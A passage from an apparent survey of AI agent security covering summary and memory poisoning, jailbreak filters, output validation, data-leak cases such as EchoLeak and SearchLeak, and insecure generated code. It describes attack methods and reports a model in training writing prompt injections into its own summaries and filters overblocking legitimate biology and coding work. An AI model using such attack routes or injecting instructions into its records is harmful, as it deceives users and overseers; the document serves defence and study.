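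A better summary would not solve this. The models that wrote the summaries flagged injected instructions almost every time, but rarely flagged a false account number, because a real notice would contain one too. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text, without a record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then

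p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, their total variation distance, is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the forgery perfectly imitates real notices, the distance is 0, so the system must accept forged and real ones equally often.

The remedy is to keep the user's original messages. The program attaches a cryptographic tag to each message as it arrives and carries the messages through compaction unchanged. Before Progent drafts a policy, a gate checks that the messages are authentic, complete and in order. If they are not, the agent gets no permissions. The check takes less than half a millisecond.

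Fei and colleagues tested the gate in 40 attacked sessions. Seven attacks succeeded when Progent read the summary, but none did when Progent read the authenticated messages and only the agent read the summary. Labelling the summary as a tool result also stopped every attack in this test. But in the rent test, this labelling left Progent with only the latest request, and its policies allowed payment to anyone.

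Reloading the original messages also helps the agent complete tasks. With the gate in place, it completed 26 of the 40 tasks when it worked from the user's messages and 19 when it read the summary as a tool result. Without compaction, it completed 27. But if the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the original messages can't show that the notice is forged.

Summaries have also caused trouble without an outside attacker. Fei and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from a Codex user that a summary had recorded the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation. They also cite an OpenAI report on a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries. In October, OpenAI changed Codex's action reviewer to attribute summaries to the assistant. In Fei and colleagues' tests with an altered summary, the reviewer approved 5 of the attacker's 33 calls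 before the change and none after it.

### Labels that bind a memory to its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses the origin of text to control actions in later sessions. A program outside the model labels each memory by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source. The memory's wording does not affect the label.

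The label must stay with untrusted text even after what Louck calls laundering, which makes the text look trustworthy. The agent may rewrite a web page as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or several planted entries may seem to confirm each other. Under Louck's rule, anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, so the note about security updates would keep the web page's label however the agent reworded it.

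Before a consequential action, such as a payment, a gate finds the value that matters, such as the recipient. If an untrusted memory supplied that value, the gate blocks the action unless at least two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that exact action. Two copies of a web page do not count as independent, and neither do two services that share a data source.

Louck's separation theorem has three parts. First, laundering can defeat any gate that relies on a memory's content or on source links that rewriting can erase. Second, the system must record a memory's origin when it writes the memory. Third, labels that laundering cannot upgrade, together with the approval rule, are enough to stop untrusted memories from causing consequential actions. A program checked the theorem in a small model with three memories and up to two sessions, and the third part held in all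 3,270 reachable states. Louck also gives an argument for stores of any size, partly checked by machine and partly worked out by hand.

The main test compared four classes of defence, and a baseline with no defence, on eight models from six companies. The models are all old now.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
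|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of derivation (lineage) | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound labels | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The gate only compares stored labels, so each decision took 1.3 microseconds, compared with about 2 seconds for a model that judges the content. In a separate test on Mem0, which Yang and colleagues also studied, the labels survived the system's rewriting because the gate keeps its own record of them. The defence reduced the attack success rate in that test from 50% to zero.

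The 0% result depends on correct labels, which the benchmark supplied. With correct labels, the rule blocks these attacks by design, so the result confirms that the program follows its rule but gives little indication of how often a real system would mislabel something. Louck also wrote simplified versions of the rival defences, so the table compares decision rules rather than finished products. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources.

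The 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only those that trusted sources supported. Legitimate actions supported only by an untrusted source always needed the user's confirmation. Louck has not measured how often real tasks have two independent sources, so the number of interruptions in practice is unknown.

### False memories in written answers

Louck's gate would keep the agent from acting on the false note by paying for new accounting software, but the agent could still recommend it. The gate checks consequential actions and lets ordinary answers through. Louck reports that bias in answers remained high under every defence tested.

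*MemPoison* (2026) measured how poisoned memories affect an agent's answers. Without a defence, 55% to 67% of answers shifted towards what the attacker wanted, depending on the model. A filter for unusual memories reduced the figure to 43%, and one that removed suspicious content from memories reduced it to 27%.

Origin labels could still help if the program shows them to the user. A user might accept "security updates end in March" but check it if the program adds "according to a web page read six weeks ago". Showing the label only to the model may achieve little, since a similar label made no difference when the coding agent described earlier chose between two packages.

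A false answer can also bypass the gate through the user. If the user believes it and tells the agent to buy a replacement, the order comes from a trusted origin, so the gate correctly allows the purchase even though it was prompted by a false sentence on a web page.

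## Filtering harmful content in requests and outputs

The defences described so far protect users from outsiders who tamper with what an agent reads or remembers. But the user can also be the attacker, for example by asking an agent to help make a chemical weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get around this training. A content filter adds a second barrier, a classifier that scores requests or outputs for harmful content and blocks or flags those with high scores.

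### From a written policy to a working filter

A filter starts from a written policy on what to block and allow. The hardest cases are dual-use, where the same work can help attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block |
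| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Next, the developer needs examples of harmful and harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated many of theirs from the policy itself, which they call a constitution. It lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated and paraphrased these and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the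 same content in many forms. A classifier trained without the harmless categories might treat any mention of chemicals as a sign of harm.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers. One scores the request before the model answers. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, so that a program can stop a harmful answer partway through. After each token, this second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If zᵢ is its raw score after token i, the estimate after token t is

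pₜ = max σ(zᵢ) over all i ≤ t,

where σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The estimate uses the highest score so far because the program can't undo a decision to stop.

The program blocks the answer when pₜ passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of half a percentage point on ordinary multi-turn conversations.

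The software around the classifier needs testing too. In one exercise, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Refusing is only one possible response to a flagged request. Anthropic now sends most flagged requests for its Fable models to a less capable model, which may answer them. It blocks others outright, including attempts to extract a model's reasoning.

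### Fixed categories, run-time policies and probes

Some filters, such as Meta's open classifier Llama Guard 4, sort text into hazard categories fixed in training. A developer who needs a new category usually has to train the classifier further. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-Safeguard instead takes the developer's policy as input along with the text, so the developer can change a rule by editing the policy.

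Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a filter. They tried a plain prompt, one that asked the model to reason first, and one with 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. All these models are old now, and a current model might apply a written policy more reliably.

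Both filters did poorly in the independent tests on agents described earlier, where they often interfered with harmless work. But those tests involved poisoned recordings and injected instructions, so they are weak evidence of how well the filters block requests for dangerous information, which is closer to their intended use.

A third option is a probe on the main model's activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one that computes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer after each token. It adds almost no computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

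Training a probe to work on unfinished answers is awkward. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5, since half of the answers that begin this way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the error at token t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

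where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s in the answer, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with high scores dominate training, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score without much penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer costs it a great deal.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

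### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system, whose results are easily confused. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417).

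None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

The second version covered chemical weapons and had a longer list of harmless categories. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so the increase is about 19 refusals. Human attackers did not target this version, so their thousands of hours of testing are not direct evidence of its strength.

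Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needs detailed answers at ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A filter can therefore be useful even if it sometimes fails. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of help.

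### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. These methods also make the model less capable. Two jailbreaks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Better jailbreaks might reduce the quality of the answers less.

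Their main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the older system, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. Only the exchanges flagged by this first classifier, about 10% of traffic, went on to the exchange classifier.

In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

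| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

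The saving in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and bounties also changed between some of the tests.

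Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their implementation of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The two intermediate systems refused even less traffic than the final one.

Attackers can also be stronger than bounty hunters. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an automated attack that got past filters at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

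### Why most flags can be false alarms

Harmful outputs are rare, as poisoned documents are, so most of the outputs that an accurate filter flags can still be harmless. If 100 of a million outputs are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag 95 harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
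| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 flags (8.7%) are correct. Catching all 100 harmful outputs would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

The same reasoning applies to the 2026 system, whose refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. A developer that banned users after a single refusal would therefore ban mostly innocent people.

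Screening in two stages lets the developer set the first threshold low enough to miss very little, because a false alarm at that stage only sends the exchange to a better classifier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a subject such as biology before a classifier that needs more compute examines it.

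### When two filters are better than one

If two filters each miss 5% of harmful outputs, and the system blocks whatever either one flags, it might seem that only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% would get through. That holds only if their errors are independent. In general, for two filters that each miss a share m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.05 and no correlation, the result is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.6%, more than ten times as high. If both filters miss exactly the same outputs, the second adds nothing.

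Filters trained on the same examples are likely to have similar blind spots. An attacker can also make two filters fail together more often by searching for text that passes both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that changes in formatting, characters or language can get text past a filter without changing its meaning, and two filters might well share that weakness.

On a sample of prompts from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming exercise, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone. Adding the classifier on requests cut this to 2%, and adding the one on outputs as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier, which works from different text than the request classifier, therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the other two defences.

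Cunningham and colleagues examined the correlation more directly. A probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all of them had similar training data. Averaging the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers did.

Blocking whatever either filter flags also increases false alarms, to as much as 0.2% if each filter wrongly flags 0.1%. Requiring both filters to agree reduces false alarms, but an attack then succeeds if it gets past either one. If each filter independently misses 5% of harmful outputs, 9.75% would get through. The 2026 system partly shares this weakness, because an exchange that the probe never escalates doesn't reach the classifier.

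### What changes when the model is an agent

Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on a chatbot, but an agent can divide a harmful project into searches, notes and drafts that each look harmless. Luo and colleagues review a study by Chen and colleagues in which malicious users supplied part of a research agent's plan or presented a harmful request as academic research. The agents complied almost completely with requests that the same models would have refused in a chat.

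The finished report can also be more useful to an attacker than a chat answer. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' harmful reports were better organised and had more technical detail. Luo and colleagues point out that ordinary safety tests check whether a model refuses, not how usable the result is or how much scattered information it brings together.

Training an agent to search may also weaken its refusals. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues (not the MemoryDojo team), which found that reinforcement learning for search eroded safety behaviour the models had learned earlier. This is probably because the training rewards finding an answer, which a refusal doesn't provide. Zhan and colleagues (2026) likewise report that search agents produced harmful outputs more often than the models they were built from. They propose rewarding safety and usefulness together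 during training.

A good reason to have a separate filter is that it keeps its own training when the agent's refusals weaken. A probe is less separate because it reads the agent's activations, which further training can change, so a developer should test the probe again after retraining the agent.

To catch harm that an agent spreads over many steps, a filter has to score the whole trajectory, which is the record of the user's request, the agent's actions, what it read and what it wrote. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, and each step the agent takes is twice as likely in a harmful task as in a harmless one. If the steps are independent, the odds that the task is harmful after n steps are

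2ⁿ : 9,999.

The chance is 0.02% after one step, 9% after 10 and 77% after 15. A filter that scored each step alone would never give a score above 0.02%, which is too low for any sensible filter to flag.

Real steps are not independent, so this overstates how fast the evidence builds up. A vaccine researcher's agent might take 15 steps that all resemble those of someone making a weapon. A trajectory filter can combine evidence about the task, but it often can't determine who the user is or what they intend.

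There is little evidence on how well such filters work. The exchange classifier is a small step towards them, because it reads a request and its answer together. The earlier tests in which GPT-5 models judged an agent's actions against the user's goal gave very uneven results. The length of an agent's record is another difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues limited the exchanges in their probe analysis to 20,000 tokens, but an agent that reads 200 pages of 1,000 tokens each has ten times as much text in its record.

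False alarms add up over many steps, as they do over many retrieved pages. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 steps has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. The flagged text may not come from the user. Anthropic says the checks on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models cover memory, search results and files as well as the latest message. Someone could therefore plant harmful-looking text on a web page to interrupt agents that read it.

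A research agent can hold back its report until a filter has scored the full text. The delay would be irritating in a chat, but a research agent's user already expects to wait several minutes. The filter would catch explicit instructions for causing harm, but not a report whose only fault is a false conclusion.

### Legitimate work that filters block

A filter can have a low average refusal rate and still block many requests from one profession. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Biology and security filters most affect people who work in those fields.

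Anthropic deliberately accepted this cost when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The cybersecurity filter also had an unusually wide "safety margin", so it blocked many requests that Anthropic considered probably harmless. Anthropic reported that government and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but acknowledged that many users found the filters too broad.

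One such user was Patro, a computer scientist who maintains a program for analysing gene activity. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes how the filter immediately flagged a request for Fable 5 to help rewrite the program in another programming language, and offered to send the request to an older model. The job was ordinary programming, but the program's subject may have set off the filter.

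A dispute over security work shows how hard it is to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), argued that the researchers had made a defender's normal request. They had asked the model to fix insecure code, then manually turned its output into tests of the fixes. Moussouris said that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

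In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the work was routine and that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The added false positives support Moussouris's argument, at least for this filter.

Another complaint was that users could not see some of the blocking. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was designed to give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower. It called its choice of a hidden filter "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to visibly moving these requests to an older model. A hidden downgrade is especially troublesome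 for agents, since neither the user nor the next program would know that a step needed checking.

Developers can reduce over-blocking by improving the classifier. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology policy to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new examples. The number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%, which mostly helped people with health and study questions. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses, so it is unclear how much the change weakened security, if at all.

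They can also change what the filter blocks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the security filter intervenes about 60% less often per coding session. Part of the reduction came from allowing users to look for software flaws, which the earlier filter had often blocked. Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing and exploits to weaker models.

For the remaining dual-use work, the text of a request often can't show whether the person asking is a defender or an attacker, so Anthropic checks who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programmes for capabilities that the ordinary filters restrict. These programmes suit established laboratories better than independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose. At launch, Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1, the version with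 looser filters, to a set of organisations in the United States.

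## Validating output that another program will use

Output validation means checking or transforming a model's output before another program displays, runs or stores it. It is needed because text that a content filter rightly passes as harmless can still do damage in another program. For example, the characters `<img` are only text in an email draft, but in a web page they make the browser fetch a picture.

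### Output as untrusted input

A program that receives a model's output should treat it like text typed by a stranger. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to "treat the model as any other user". Anyone who can influence what a model reads can influence what it writes, so a program that passes the output straight to a database gives that person indirect access to the database. With prompt injection, that person may be someone who wrote a web page the model reads.

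Most of the controls are older than language models. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to two long-known software weaknesses: failing to encode or escape output, and rebuilding program objects from untrusted data. The right control depends on which program receives the output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

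A web browser runs any script it finds in a page, so if a chat page inserts the model's answer unchanged, a script in the answer runs with the user's login. This attack is called cross-site scripting. Escaping prevents it by replacing special characters with codes that only display them, such as `&lt;` for `<`. The escaping has to suit the place where the output is used, because escaping for a web page won't protect a database and could put `Smith &amp; Sons` on a printed invoice.

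If a program builds a database query by pasting in the surname O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the value early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. A parameterised query avoids this by sending a fixed command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`, and supplying the surname separately. Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the whole query. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat assistant to delete every table, and the program runs the query the model writes. A read-only database account would have prevented the loss.

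A shell, the program that runs typed commands, is riskier because it treats all its input as commands. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *artificial intelligence insecure output handling* says never to run model output automatically. A coding agent can't follow this literally because it has to run commands, but it can run them in a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment without the user's other files and with little or no network access, so a bad command can damage only what is inside. If the agent needs only one known program, the developer can pass the model's text directly to that program as an argument, without using a shell.

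Terminals respond to escape codes, invisible sequences that change colours or move the cursor. According to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, these codes can also clear the screen, draw fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did not filter them from tool descriptions or tool output. An attacker could therefore hide text from the user, which is a serious problem when the user is deciding whether to approve an action. Deleting all control characters except line breaks and tabs before displaying the text prevents this.

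When the receiver is another agent, the sender can use typed messages, which have fixed fields instead of free text. OWASP describes a chatbot that passes its answer unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. If the extension accepted only a message type such as `order_status` with an order number, the chatbot could not tell it to shut down. If a typed message includes a free-text field, that field can still contain a prompt injection, so the receiving agent should get as few free-text fields as possible.

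### Schemas and constrained decoding

Typed messages and tool calls need output in an exact format. A schema defines this format by listing the fields, the type of each one and the values it may take. A program can check the output against the schema, reject it if it doesn't match and prompt the model to try again.

Constrained decoding prevents most mismatches from occurring at all. Let A(s) be the set of tokens that can follow the text s and still lead to output that matches the schema. Before choosing each token v, the program replaces the model's probability p(v | s) with

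p′(v | s) = p(v | s) / Σ p(u | s) if v is in A(s), and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all tokens u in A(s).

Suppose a currency field permits only EUR and USD, and each code is one token. The model gives EUR a probability of 0.3, USD 0.1 and GBP 0.6. Constrained decoding removes GBP and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The output will contain a permitted currency, but it is probably the wrong one, because the model's most likely answer was GBP. A schema should therefore include a value such as `other` or `unknown`, so that the program can send these cases to a person.

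The program still has to check that the output is complete, because the model may reach its length limit before closing the last bracket. It also has to check the output's meaning, since a schema specifies only its form.

### A refund with the wrong amount

Suppose a shop's agent handles complaints and writes refund orders for a payment program. The schema requires an order number, an amount between 0.01 and 1,000, a currency and one of three reasons. A customer complains about a damaged lamp, and the agent writes:

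`{"order": "A-1042", "amount": 480.00, "currency": "EUR", "reason": "damaged"}`

This matches the schema. But the customer paid €48.00 for the order and has already received €10.00 back. The model may have misplaced a decimal point, or the customer's message may have contained a false price. The payment program doesn't need to find out which, because it can apply the rule

amount ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded.

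The limit is €48.00 − €10.00 = €38.00, so the program rejects the order. It would also reject €48.00, which the model might produce if asked to correct the decimal point.

The figures on the right of the rule must come from the shop's own records. If the program took the amount paid from the model's output, the same mistake could appear on both sides. The program should also confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, or the agent could refund a more expensive order placed by someone else. It should check and pay in a single database transaction. Otherwise, two refunds of €30 could arrive together and both pass, because each check would run before the other payment was recorded.

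A safer design leaves the amount out of the model's output. The agent names the order and the damaged item, and the program looks up the price. The model then can't get the amount wrong, though it can still name the wrong item. Neither design can verify that the item was damaged.

### Leaks through links and images

Some output causes harm as soon as a program displays it. Many chat programs turn Markdown, a simple formatting language, into web pages with links and images. An image that loads automatically can send private data out in its address, with no tool call for an action permission to block.

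The best-known case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in the email. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but its answer contained an image address with confidential data in it, and the user's browser sent that data to the attacker when it requested the image.

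Three safeguards failed. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because the email was worded like a request to its human recipient. A filter that removed links from Copilot's answers caught only one of Markdown's link formats. A content security policy, which limits the domains a browser may load from, blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore reached the attacker's server through Teams.

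Aim Security researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11, saying it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since started removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from content that comes from outside, and that it has reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot.

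A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described the same kind of leak in Copilot's enterprise search. The attack began when the user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot neutralised images only once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. This time the request went through Bing, a permitted domain whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

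The simplest control is never to load outside images automatically. Google's Gemini works this way, according to a Google statement quoted by Checkmarx, a software security company. If the product needs images, the developer can restrict addresses to approved domains and exclude any domain that fetches or redirects to other addresses. Varonis adds that the program must clean the output as it displays it, which would have closed the gap in SearchLeak. Reddy and Gujral also expect strict browser policies to stop this kind of leak, but their comparison of controls is theoretical.

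Links that need a click are harder to handle, because users want them. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by not displaying links at all. That would suit a research agent poorly, because its readers need to check its citations. The program could instead permit only addresses that exactly match ones the search tool returned, so that the model can't add data to them. Some information could still escape. If an attacker had planted 1,000 addresses in the results, the model's choice among them could reveal three digits of a security code.

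### Vulnerabilities in generated code

A code repository is harder to protect than a browser or a database, because it is supposed to accept code. Escaping would make the code useless, and a sandbox protects only the machine where the agent tests the code. The code may later run on a company's servers with access to customer data. Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026).

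*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. But even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the relevant attack in only 25.1% of tasks. That figure doesn't estimate the rate for generated code in general, because most of the tasks came from the hardest cases in a collection of known flaws.

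The agents did best on flaws that a local check can prevent. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, such as not writing past the end of a buffer, produced code that was both working and secure. The figure was 2.4% for preventing a server from fetching addresses it shouldn't, the flaw that let Bing relay data in SearchLeak, and 0.7% for withholding data that a user shouldn't see. Preventing the last two kinds of flaw requires a policy on who may see or reach what, and the instructions didn't contain one.

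Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by about 16 percentage points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. The reminder is easy to add, so it is worth including, but it barely helped with flaws that depend on an unstated policy.

The security of existing code also affects the security of what an agent writes. Sun and colleagues had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, and varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average. They studied accidental flaws, but note that someone could deliberately plant vulnerable code to the same effect. This would be another way to manipulate an agent without giving it instructions.

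When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate review step is therefore likely to catch many flaws that an agent introduces while concentrating on the task. The test included only vulnerable code, so it did not measure the false positive rate. A different model may be a better reviewer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six agents produced secure code for 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent.

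### What code scanners catch

Static analysis examines code for vulnerabilities without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes two common tools. Semgrep looks for patterns in the code's syntax, and CodeQL can also trace how data moves from one function to another, for instance from a web form to a database query.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,696 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and got at least one alert in 46.4% of them. These files are closer to everyday code than a benchmark of hard cases is, but most came from versions of ChatGPT that are now old. The figure also depends on CodeQL's accuracy.

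Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked the accuracy of two static analyzers, Semgrep and CodeQL, by reviewing 1,080 generated code samples themselves. They judged 61% of the samples secure, compared with 60% for Semgrep and 80% for CodeQL. But only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the researchers' judgement of which samples were secure.

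If a match means the same verdict on a sample, these percentages also determine how many flaws each tool found.

| Scanner | Samples flagged | Vulnerable samples caught | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 40% | 56% | 45% |
| CodeQL | 20% | 26% | 50% |

On this reading, a tool that labelled every sample secure would have matched the reviewers as often as CodeQL did. A clean report is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, but scanners are still worth running because they take few resources to run and can point to a specific line.

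Pattern-based rules also can't detect missing authorisation checks or errors in business logic, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. These overlap with the policy flaws that agents are worst at avoiding, so a scanner will miss many of those flaws in an agent's code. A developer can catch some of them by writing the policy as a test, such as one that logs in as one customer and tries to open another customer's order.

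### Invented package names

Generated code often depends on packages of software that developers share through public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for someone to install it, which is known as slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned in the answers did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several AI companies.

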